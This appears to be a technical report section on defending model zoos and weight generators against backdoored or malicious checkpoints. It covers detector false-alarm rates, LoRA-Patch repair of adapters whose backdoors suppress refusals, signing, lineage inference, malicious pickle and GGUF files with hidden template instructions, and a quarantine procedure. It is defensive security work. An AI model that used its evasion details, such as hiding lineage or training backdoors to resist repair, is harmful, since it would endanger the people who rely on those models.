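AUC doesn't show how many alarms will be false, because that depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a builder has 10,000 checkpoints, of which 10 have backdoors, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of backdoored checkpoints and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. It catches 9 of the 10, but also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean checkpoints. Of some 509 alarms, only 9, or 1.8 per cent, are real. In general, if p is the proportion of checkpoints with backdoors, t the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f the proportion of clean ones it flags, then

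share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

These rates are realistic. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoors made by editing weights directly, a detector caught 91.43 per cent of edited checkpoints and flagged 9.68 per cent of clean ones. On the same 10,000 checkpoints, it would raise about 976 alarms, compared with about 221 at HTell's rates, of which 10 would be real. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five backdoored models correctly but called the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so a builder who discarded every model it flagged would have none left.

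A zoo builder can tolerate many false alarms. Discarding all 509 flagged checkpoints leaves about 9,491, one of which has a backdoor. This lowers the rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, and the builder loses only 5 per cent of the clean training examples. False alarms are a bigger problem for a hospital that has to decide about one flagged network. If backdoors are equally rare among the networks it considers, the flagged one is 98 per cent likely to be clean, but the hospital must still either reject it or pay for a closer investigation.

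The same difference affects how to combine detectors. Suppose a second detector has the same rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. A builder could discard every checkpoint that either detector flags, which would catch 99 per cent of the backdoors but also lose about 974 clean checkpoints. Someone judging single products might act only when both detectors raise an alarm. That would reduce the 509 alarms to about 33, 8 of them real, but miss about 2 of the 10 backdoors.

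The detector used on generated networks should use a different method from the one used on the checkpoints. If a generator copies a backdoored checkpoint that the first detector missed, that detector would probably miss the copy too.

False alarms do more harm if they fall mainly on unusual checkpoints. Suppose that 300 of the 9,990 clean checkpoints come from a rare kind of training, and that the detector flags 60 per cent of these but only 3.3 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, but the zoo loses 180 of its 300 rare examples. The rank-16 threshold described above would be even worse, because it would remove every clean adapter of rank 32. A generator trained on the remaining checkpoints would learn from less variety and might serve users with uncommon needs poorly. If the records are good enough to define the groups, a builder can check for this by comparing the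 proportion of checkpoints flagged in each group.

### Ordinary detectors on generated networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of a backdoor detector on the output of a weight generator. Weight-based detectors may work poorly on it because generated weights can be measurably less varied than trained ones, as with p-diff and Biggs and colleagues' system. A detector calibrated on ordinary networks could flag every generated network as abnormal, or miss real backdoors if the generator smooths out the extreme values the detector relies on. Changing an adapter's rank, a much simpler modification, caused both kinds of failure.

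Khilar partly corrects for differences in training. Some clean models with an unfamiliar training recipe looked suspicious because fine-tuning had changed their weights by an unusual amount overall. Rescaling every model's weight change to the typical size among clean models reduced the false alarms from two in six to none, and the method still detected every backdoor. Rescaling corrects for the size of the change, but generated weights may also differ in other ways.

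Behavioural methods are more likely to carry over, since they do not depend on what normal weights look like. But they need a working network, so they would reveal little about Falk and colleagues' larger networks until someone had fine-tuned them. HTell might also raise false alarms if small errors in a generated head made that head favour one class.

The best auditing method may depend on the generator. In TrojAI, weight analysis suited models fine-tuned from a common source, while trigger reconstruction did better on models trained from scratch. By analogy, weight analysis should work best on generated networks that share an ancestor, such as those of Biggs and colleagues, provided that the ancestor is clean. Trigger reconstruction would suit Piven and colleagues' networks better, because they have no common ancestor.

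To measure a backdoor detector's false-alarm rate, researchers could train a generator on checkpoints they had made themselves from clean data, run the detector on several hundred of the generated networks, and count the alarms. To measure missed backdoors, they would need checkpoints they had deliberately poisoned. Recalibrating the detector on a generator's outputs to lower a high false-alarm rate would be risky. If all the outputs had inherited the same backdoor, the detector would learn to treat traces of that backdoor as normal.

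### Repairing a suspect model

A builder can discard a suspect checkpoint, but a user may have no good replacement and prefer to repair it. TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the corresponding accuracies on ordinary inputs. A perfect repair scores 1. For clean models, only the second factor counts, so a repair that damages them scores lower.

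The best image-classifier repair in the final report scored above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. It corrects the signals inside the network as it runs, using 300 reference images for comparison. Repairs of language models were much less successful. In one set of results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best system scored 0.52, and the backdoors it tried to remove still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure of having done so.

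*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repairs adapters whose trigger makes a language model comply with harmful requests. It runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtracts the average internal activity on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing. A poisoned adapter shifts this direction further from the trusted base model's direction than a clean adapter does. While the model runs, LoRA-Patch pushes the activity in the model's last eight layers back towards the base model's direction, with a smaller correction for the adapter.

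The team tested the patch against five kinds of backdoor in adapters for mathematics and for common-sense questions. The table shows the averages before and after patching.

| Base model | Attack success, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Attack success, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% |
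| Mistral-7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% |

TrojAI's formula gives a fidelity of 0.48 for Llama-3-8B on mathematics and only 0.09 for Mistral on common sense. Building the patch for Llama-3-8B takes only about 15 seconds and 23 gigabytes of graphics memory. The patch outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, which left average attack success on that model at 78.4 per cent. When Huo and colleagues trained the backdoors to resist the patch, its average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56 to 22 per cent. The method is specific to backdoors that suppress refusals, so it probably would not fix one that inserts a false fact, for example.

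LoRA-Patch would not help a zoo builder because it leaves the adapter's weights unchanged, so a generator given the patched adapter would be trained on the same poisoned weights. To clean a checkpoint for training, a builder would have to change the weights, and finding a trace of the backdoor does not show which ones to change. When Khilar restored all the weights in which the method had found the trigger to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. For a zoo with thousands of other checkpoints, discarding the suspect one takes less work and is safer than trying to repair it.

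## Provenance records and lineage inference

When an audit finds a poisoned checkpoint, discarding it protects only generators trained afterward. Someone must still find the generators already trained on it and the networks they produced, which requires provenance records or a way to reconstruct missing ones.

An investigator may want to know whether a file is the one its publisher released, how it was produced, or which earlier models it descends from. Hashes and signatures can show that a file is the released one. Signed build records and proofs of training concern how it was produced. Ancestry is the hardest to establish, because the weights are often the only evidence available on a public hub.

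### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight in the file produces an unrelated string. A hash posted beside a file reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. Publishers therefore sign the hash with a private key. Only the holder of that key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

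The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted this to models, which often consist of many large files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate file that lists the hash of every file in the model and contains one signature over the whole list. To verify a download, the user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the model passes only if every file matches, though users can check only the files they load.

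If a signing key leaks, a thief can sign malicious files in the owner's name. The specification also supports Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's existing account and records each signature in a public log.

Some publishers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub, Kaggle, that automatically signs each upload under the uploader's identity. Hugging Face accepted signed changes but had no stated policy on signing, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

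Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, finds that operators who serve models still have to set up signature checks by hand. Servers commonly fetch a model from an address whose contents can change, without checking that it is the expected file. Kliukovkin proposes digest pinning, in which the operator records the expected hash and the server rejects any file with a different hash. Hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time.

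A zoo builder could pin hashes in the same way. The SHA-256 hashes of 2,000 checkpoints take up only 64 kilobytes, and they would show which version of each file the builder used even if the uploader later replaced the file.

Hashes cannot reveal copying if the copy differs at all from the original. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but gives its file an unrelated hash. A generator's near-copy of a checkpoint also has an unrelated hash, because its weights are slightly different.

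### Build records and proof of training

A build record describes how someone produced a file. In SLSA, a software security framework, the record contains the builder's identity, instructions, parameters, environment variables and the hashes of all dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For a fine-tuned checkpoint, the dependencies would include the parent model and the training data. Software can already sign such records, but the OMS format did not include them when it launched. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among the planned additions.

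A signature on a build record does not prove that the record is true. The most direct check is to repeat the process and compare hashes, but this can fail even for a short, mostly mechanical step. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies quantised (rounded) language models. Someone other than the original publisher usually does the rounding, so the publisher's signature does not cover the files that people run.

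Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of such models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to rebuild its files exactly. The file format has no field for the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), and nobody had described it elsewhere. Only 19 repositories listed the release of the conversion program used.

For four repositories, the published information alone was not enough to reproduce any of the files in a common four-bit format. Liu and Tsai then added one compiler setting and, for some models, a list of the layers to round more finely. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight test files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

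Proof-of-training schemes aim to let others verify claims about a model's training mathematically instead of trusting whoever signed them. For instance, a developer could prove that training had left out a certain kind of harmful data without revealing the rest of the data. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of safeguards for models with public weights, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge that such proofs take far too much computation for training runs with billions of weights. Existing schemes also cover only simple properties of the training process. Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful in niche applications at best.

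A generated network should be much easier to check, because generating it takes seconds or minutes. Anyone with the generator, the request and the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) can run the generator again and compare the results. This verifies only the generation step, so they must still trust whoever trained the generator and the checkpoints. If the generator is as quick to train as Biggs and colleagues' flow model, an outsider who has the zoo could also repeat its training.

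### What hubs leave out

Few uploaders record where a model came from, even in an unsigned form. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that more than half of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, the page meant to describe a model. Fewer than 30 per cent list a parent model, and only 8 per cent include licence details. Estimates vary with the sample. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which 32 per cent had a specified licence and 14 per cent had disclosed training datasets.

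Large developers also publish little on the subject. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found that none mentioned provenance or forensic methods, though the developers may do more than they report.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues propose to fill the gaps with a Model Atlas, a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow leads from a parent to a model derived from it. Labels on the points and arrows would record facts such as accuracy, licence, training data and the type of change. Researchers who found a bias in one model could follow the arrows to every descendant that might share it. The team's first version, built from existing documentation, covers about 63,000 models.

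In this version, 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models that the team identified were no longer on the hub. One deleted version of Stable Diffusion had left 3,038 broken references in the records of other models. An investigator who traced a fault to a deleted model could not test it unless someone had kept a copy.

The atlas can also help guess missing facts about a model. Guessing the most common licence among a model's siblings was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for guessing the most common licence overall. These guesses are useful for searching, but they do not give a zoo builder permission to use a checkpoint.

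One alternative to inferring a model's origins is to require better documentation. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues expect this to fail, as it has for computer code, and point out that it would not help with the millions of models already online. The Kaggle prototype weakens the first argument, because a hub can record the uploader and the hashes with no effort from the author. But these records do not identify a model's parents or training data, so there is still a case for inferring them.

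### Recovering a family tree from weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model tends to be closer to its parent than to more distant relatives. Fine-tuning also keeps the parent's ordering of hidden units, so the two models' weights can be compared directly. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduced MoTHer, a method that uses these similarities to reconstruct family trees from weights alone.

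Distance cannot show which of two related models came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

K = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the mean weight in the layer, and E means the average. The numbers −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Two outliers, −2 and 2, among six zeros have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4. The team found that kurtosis generally rises during broad pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so if one model was fine-tuned from another, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that contradicts the direction suggested by kurtosis.

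On 105 fully fine-tuned vision models that the team had trained, MoTHer recovered three of five family trees perfectly and 85 per cent of the links in the other two. It also recovered all but one link among five official releases of Stable Diffusion.

Ordinary uploads proved much harder, because people re-upload exact copies, publish rounded versions and share many nearly identical models. For the Model Atlas, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues therefore designed a method around the habits of hub users:

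1. Group the models into families by weight distance. To save time, compare only about 100 randomly chosen hidden units per model.
2. Sort each family by upload date and look for parents only among earlier models. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent came first 99.73 per cent of the time.
3. Assume that exact copies and quantised models have no children. This was true of 99.41 per cent of the quantised models.
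4. For each remaining model, find its five nearest neighbours. If their distances differ widely, choose the nearest earlier model as the parent.
5. If the distances are similar, check whether they grow with the time between uploads. If they do, the models are probably successive checkpoints from one training run, so again choose the nearest earlier one. Otherwise they are probably siblings trained with different settings, so choose the oldest neighbour.
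6. For merged models, which have several parents, use the parents named in the documentation, since popular merging software usually lists them.

The team tested the method on three families from Hugging Face whose real links were known. The table gives the percentage of links each method recovered.

| Family | Atlas method | MoTHer | Assigning every model to the most common parent |
|---|---|---|---|
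| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9% | 32.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1% | 50.5% | 36.8% |

A lineage inference method that gets about four links in five right is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but errors accumulate over generations. If each link has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, a chain of four links is entirely right only 41 per cent of the time.

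Much of the improvement also comes from knowing how people use hubs. Without the rule about quantised models, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 36.6 per cent. The method might do worse on a private collection whose users have other habits or which lacks reliable dates. All the models in the test families have documented parents, and undocumented models may differ from them.

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could also evade the method by shuffling the hidden units before uploading. This would make the model look unrelated to its parent without changing its behaviour.

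### Independence tests and watermarks

An investigator who already suspects a particular parent can ask the narrower question of whether the two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for this, which take little computation for a single pair. Testing a whole hub would take far more, because 1.5 million models form more than a trillion pairs. Sorting models by architecture would rule out many of them.

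The review identifies four further gaps in heritage methods. They mostly do not cover merged models and rarely work across architectures. They do not measure how much each of several parents contributed, and they need to be more robust against people who deliberately conceal a model's origin. All four gaps matter for weight generators, which can combine many checkpoints and sometimes output an architecture that none of those checkpoints has.

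A watermark is a mark that the developer adds in advance. Some watermarks are applied only while a model generates text or images, and anyone running the model can switch them off. More durable ones are built into the weights, as either an unusual response to a secret input or a faint pattern of noise. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning can make current watermarks for attributing a model's outputs undetectable. Some marks in the weights are harder to remove but remain vulnerable to distillation, in which a new model learns from the marked model's outputs. Researchers lack a standard benchmark that applies several of these changes in sequence.

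No one appears to have tested whether a weight generator would pass on a watermark from a checkpoint in its zoo. A watermark that relies on a secret response is much like a backdoor, so a replica of the checkpoint should keep it, but an average of many checkpoints might lose it. An owner therefore could not treat a missing watermark as evidence that the builder left the checkpoint out of the zoo.

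Wang and colleagues call for a different mark, which the generator would add to its own output. This mark would identify the generator but not the checkpoints a given network was derived from. It could still help later zoo builders recognise generated weights and limit how many they train on, provided the mark survived any fine-tuning in between.

### A network with thousands of parents

A family tree gives each model one parent, but the Model Atlas allows several, so it suits merges of two or three models. Every network from a generator trained on 2,000 checkpoints has, in a sense, the same 2,000 parents.

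The simplest solution is to put the generator into the graph. Linking 2,000 checkpoints directly to 10,000 generated networks would take 20 million arrows. Linking them through the generator takes 12,000, with 2,000 leading in and 10,000 leading out. But this graph gives all the generated networks the same ancestry, even if one is a near-copy of a single checkpoint and another is a blend of hundreds.

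What else an investigator can learn depends on the generator. In Biggs and colleagues' system, every output is a weighted sum of zoo members, so anyone with the zoo can calculate each member's share. In Falk and colleagues' system, the anchor networks chosen for the request are the obvious candidate sources. Piven and colleagues' digit classifiers are not unusually close to any checkpoint, so closeness does not help identify their sources. Retraining the generator without a suspected checkpoint would test that checkpoint's influence more directly, but retraining a large generator is expensive.

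Existing heritage methods could mislead when applied to generated networks. The atlas method might correctly link a near-copy to its source, but it would probably assign a genuinely new network either no parent or the wrong one. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### A minimal record for a generated network

No standards body appears to have defined a provenance record for generated networks. The record proposed below combines the hashes and signatures of OMS, the build environment that Liu and Tsai found missing, the documented zoos that Wang and colleagues ask for, and the nearest-neighbour comparison used to detect memorised weights. Whoever runs the generator would sign the record together with the hash of the generated network.

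| Field | Contents | What it would let an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoo manifest | Hash, source, licence and known parents of every training checkpoint | Find out whether a checkpoint later shown to be faulty was in the zoo, and which generators used it |
| Generator version | Hash of the generator's weights, plus its code and software environment | Find all the networks made by a faulty or tampered version, and run that version again |
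| Conditioning input | The task description, prompts, data blend or anchor networks supplied with the request | Repeat the request, and test whether similar requests produce the same fault |
| Random seed | The number that determines the starting noise | Recreate the same network, then change the seed to see how often the fault appears |
| Nearest training checkpoints | The closest few, with their distances and the method used to match hidden units | Decide which checkpoints to examine first for copying, licence problems or backdoors |

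Suppose a generated road-sign classifier fails whenever a sign has a certain sticker on it. An investigator first compares the file's hash with the one in the provenance record. A mismatch means someone changed the network after the operator signed it, perhaps by harmless fine-tuning. If the hashes match, the investigator runs the recorded generator with the same input and seed. If this produces the same network, it shows that the fault came from the generator or its model zoo.

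The investigator can then generate a thousand networks with other seeds. If nearly all of them have the fault, likely causes are a flaw shared by much of the zoo or a backdoor in the generator. If only one or two have it, a copied checkpoint is more likely, and the investigator can start with the one listed in the nearest-checkpoint field.

Repeating the generation may not give an exact match. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that a different processor or compiler could change some of the stored numbers, so the record needs to include the software environment as well as a version number. Accepting small differences would be risky, because Liu and Tsai's statistical check did not detect a targeted edit, although it could distinguish random tampering from harmless numerical differences once enough weights had changed.

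The operator could keep each network's record small by storing the manifest once and putting only its hash in the record. For G.pt's 20.4 million checkpoints, the manifest's list of hashes would take up about 650 megabytes.

A published manifest would let owners check, without a membership inference attack, whether a builder had used their checkpoints. Anyone else with a copy of a checkpoint could do the same, which could expose a confidential supplier. Requests may also be confidential, for example if they contain a hospital's prompts. In both cases the operator could show the details only to an auditor.

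The manifest is the field most open to abuse, because a builder could leave a checkpoint off the list and the signature would still be valid. An outsider could detect the omission only by repeating the generator's training or by finding traces of the missing checkpoint in its output.

### Valid signatures on poisoned checkpoints

The main objection to all these records is that a signed checkpoint can still have a backdoor. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest party can validly sign a backdoored file. Google (2025), which helped develop model signing, makes its guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure. If an attacker poisons the data before training, the developer will sign the result in good faith. On a public hub, an attacker could also open a new account and sign with it.

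The objection is correct, and supporters of signing accept it. The Coalition for Secure AI states that a signature does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating build records or lists of components as proof of safety. A zoo builder must therefore still audit signed checkpoints.

Provenance records can help after an audit has failed. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that if a signer's claim turns out to be false, users can withdraw their trust from that signer and trace the affected models. This works best against organisations with a reputation to lose and does little to deter someone who can open another account, although a builder could still find everything signed by the old one.

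Recall is the more practical benefit. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that lists of software components already let users find which products contain a faulty part. A zoo manifest would do the same for checkpoints. However, if a generator had produced 10,000 networks, one bad checkpoint would cause the manifest to flag them all, even if only a few were copies of it. The operator could use the nearest-checkpoint field to contact the users most at risk first, then audit the remaining networks, since a blended network might have inherited the fault without being close to the bad checkpoint.

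A recall also depends on users hearing about it and acting on it. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can reliably stop people from using copies of open weights they have already downloaded.

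## Quarantine of untrusted checkpoints

Because recalls are unreliable, a zoo builder has good reason to quarantine untrusted checkpoints and keep bad ones out of the zoo. Quarantine begins when the builder downloads one exact version of the file and notes its source. The file then stays on an isolated machine while the builder checks the file, its record and the network's behaviour. Quarantine ends when the builder releases the checkpoint into the zoo or rejects it.

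Wang and colleagues mention "quarantine of untrusted checkpoints" once, at the end of their list of safeguards. They don't explain what it involves, which checks a checkpoint should pass, or who should run them.

The download protocol of Falk and colleagues is the closest documented example of quarantine in a weight-generation project. It doesn't mention an isolated machine, although its first check is to load the model, which is when malicious code in the file would run. The protocol records the ID of each model it keeps, but an uploader can later change the files under that ID.

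In March 2026, the cyber agencies of several countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States, revised their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The revision adds recommendations to quarantine and test AI data before internal use, and to test that models behave as expected. A checkpoint in a zoo is both a model and a training example, so a builder could reasonably follow both recommendations.

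### Why opening a file can be dangerous

Some checkpoint formats store instructions for rebuilding a model, and the loading program carries them out. Pickle, the Python format behind many PyTorch files, works this way. An attacker can add a harmful command to the instructions, and it runs as soon as someone loads the file.

A weights-only format such as SafeTensors stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, but no code. PyTorch can also read a pickle file in a weights-only mode, which accepts arrays and simple values but does not import other code. Both approaches block the most obvious attack, which is to put malicious code in a checkpoint so that it runs when someone loads the file.

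Weights-only loading leaves some risks in place. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that it shifts the need for trust to the architecture's code, which can also be malicious and without which the weights are useless. The loading program may also have flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one that let a crafted file run commands despite PyTorch's weights-only mode, and OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes another that could do the same.

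Digregorio and colleagues also tested two formats, from the Keras and Skops libraries, that describe a whole model in structured text. They found six new flaws, each of which let a crafted file run code when loaded. Many people consider such formats safe because they contain no program code, but the text specified which functions to call, so in practice it worked much like code. The developers have since fixed all six flaws.

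With permission, the team uploaded a working exploit for each flaw to Hugging Face several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three of the exploits unsafe and never finished scanning a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe", although none of its scanners supported their format, so a builder who relied on the label would have opened both.

Reassuring names can also mislead people. In a survey of 53 practitioners by the same team, 44 worried about malicious code when a Keras example had "safe mode" switched off, but only 8 did when it was on. Google's security team had told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for protection. The difference is large, though the sample is too small to represent practitioners in general.

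Model zoo builders can avoid untrusted code more easily than most users because they need only the weight values. They can refuse any checkpoint that requires its own code and run the rest with architecture code from a library they already trust.

### Running checkpoints in isolation

A scanner that only reads files has to recognise an attack by its form, so attackers can disguise the attack. Two studies from 2026 instead ran models and recorded their actions on the computer, such as opening files, connecting to a network or starting other programs.

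Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compare this activity with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is reading a password file and then sending data to another computer. Their system, ModelShield, examined 145,000 recently uploaded models from three hubs and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four scanners that only read files caught between 29 and 93 per cent of the 41. One of the malicious models posed as a low-rank adapter, which is what the builder of an adapter zoo would collect. By 19 August, further scanning of Hugging Face had found 105 more.

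Observation causes few false alarms but misses attacks that stay inactive. On a published test set, ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless files and caught 47 of 84 labelled as malicious. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, mostly printing a message, so their label is debatable. Nine others needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked. Among 10,000 models from the hubs, the scanners that only read files flagged 565. Eight of those proved malicious, and ModelShield caught five of the eight. An attack could also stay inactive until it receives a particular input or a later date arrives.

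In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) list the actions that harmless models need when a given software framework loads or runs them, and flag any other action. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries, because models that use the same framework interact with the computer in much the same way. Their system flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and the team confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They did not report inspecting the unflagged files, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown.

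The team left out another 10,815 files, 12 per cent of the collection, because they needed software that wasn't installed. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study, but a zoo builder should either install the software or reject the file, since a checkpoint that fails to run has not passed the test.

Observation is practical for a zoo. At ModelShield's average of 17.8 seconds per model, one machine could process 2,000 checkpoints in about ten hours. The risk is also high enough to justify the effort. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 from Hugging Face, about one in 2,600. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 would have a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one. The actual chance for a given zoo could be quite different, because most of the 41 used pickle or related formats.

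Both systems look for harm to the computer, so neither would notice a backdoor in the weights.

### What the largest scan could not see

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected may be lower than the title suggests.

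All five models were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. The two attackers had altered the chat template, a small script in the file that formats each prompt, to add instructions the user would not see. One of them had also hidden a program in a part of the file that loading software ignores. That attacker changed the templates only after the models had been online for days, so a scan at upload would have missed the change.

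The template and the hidden program aren't part of the weights, so they wouldn't reach a generator. Düzgün's tool can remove both and rebuild the file with the weights unchanged. The tool doesn't run the network or test what it has learned, so its scan would miss a backdoor in the weights, and the rebuilt file would still contain it.

Five in 3.27 million is also a poor estimate of how common malicious models are. At Ali and Case's rate, there would be more than 1,200. Their sample covered only six weeks of uploads and may not be typical, but it included many attacks in formats other than GGUF, the only format Düzgün's tool covers.

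An attacker can also hide a program in the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 laboratory study that stored malware in the least significant digits of the weights. The program would survive conversion to SafeTensors, but it probably wouldn't carry over to new weights from a generator trained on the checkpoint, because even a near-copy gets those digits wrong.

### An admission procedure

The procedure below combines practices that different organisations already document.

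1. **Pin and hash the file.** The builder chooses one revision of the repository, downloads it and records its hash. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports a flaw that shows why. An attacker could change a repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between a safety check and the loading of the model. Hugging Face fixed it in May 2026. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers in many places, each machine generating training data hashed the checkpoints it downloaded and discarded any that didn't match the reference.

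2. **Open it in isolation.** PyTorch's security policy, which appears in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. The sandbox should have no network access, passwords or other checkpoints. It also needs testing. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital system with automated tests that try to reach the internet from inside, and a safeguard that shuts the software down if a forbidden connection becomes possible.

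3. **Convert it to a weights-only format.** The builder copies the arrays into a SafeTensors file, checks their names and shapes against the stated architecture, and hashes the new file. This has to happen inside the sandbox, because conversion involves opening the original. The Hacker News reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way for a malicious model to hijack Hugging Face's own conversion service.

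4. **Check its record.** The builder looks for a licence, a signature, the parent models and a description of the training data, and compares the weights with those of any stated parent.

5. **Audit its behaviour.** Using trusted architecture code, the builder runs the converted network on ordinary examples and then applies backdoor detectors.

6. **Admit or reject it.** An admitted checkpoint's hashes go into the zoo manifest. The builder also keeps the hashes of rejected files, which makes it easy to recognise an exact copy uploaded under another name.

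Some companies already require parts of this. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a study of how organisations admit outside software, Microsoft's Azure service lets customers import a Hugging Face model only if it meets certain conditions, including use of the SafeTensors format, restrictions on custom code and a security scan.

The first three steps mainly protect the builder's computers. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor can easily pass them by uploading a SafeTensors file that is safe to load but contains poisoned weights. People who use the generated networks depend mostly on the fourth and fifth steps for protection, and these are the least reliable.

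### One adapter in quarantine

Suppose a builder is collecting adapters for a 7-billion-parameter language model and finds one meant to improve answers to medical questions. The adapter is a pickle file uploaded from a new account. Its page lists the base model and a licence but does not describe the training data.

The builder pins the revision, records the hash and loads the file in a sandbox. The file does not try to connect to the network or start other programs. The settings indicate a rank of 8 and changes to two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers. At 65,536 weights per matrix, the adapter should contain about 4.2 million weights, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each, and it does. Size is a crude test, but it can expose a malicious file. One that Ali and Case found was only 10 kilobytes, although the model it was supposed to contain needs about 300 megabytes.

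Conversion keeps 128 arrays, two for each changed matrix, and discards everything else in the file. The provenance record is weaker because nobody knows what the adapter was trained on, and a strict builder would reject it for that reason. This builder accepts adapters with unknown training data but marks them as a separate group so they are easier to leave out later.

For the audit, the builder attaches the adapter to a trusted copy of the base model. The combined model answers medical questions well, and two detectors that use different methods find nothing suspicious, so the builder adds the adapter to the zoo. The builder would have rejected it if either detector had raised an alarm. The builder now has good evidence that the file is safe to open, but weaker evidence that the weights are safe.

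### When a checkpoint proves bad after training

Eight months later, someone discovers that a particular phrase makes this adapter recommend a dangerous dose. By then the builder has trained a generator on the zoo, and users have requested 10,000 adapters from it. The builder should stop the generator at once, then choose between retraining it, trying to make it unlearn the adapter, and withdrawing the adapters it has produced.

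Going back to an earlier version of the generator will rarely help. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the risks of AI-written software, notes that weights cannot be rolled back to a clean state or checked entry by entry. Training usually passes over the whole zoo many times, so the bad adapter influences the generator almost from the start. An earlier version is clean only if the builder finished training it before adding the adapter to the zoo.

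Retraining requires the rest of the zoo, the training code and enough computing power. It can be quick, and Biggs and colleagues retrained without chosen models in two-minute runs, but their decoder still contained the omitted weights. To remove a bad checkpoint completely, a builder has to repeat every step that used it and leave out any other checkpoints that inherited the fault from the same parent. For HyperDiffusion's 1.4-billion-weight generator, this would take far more computing power.

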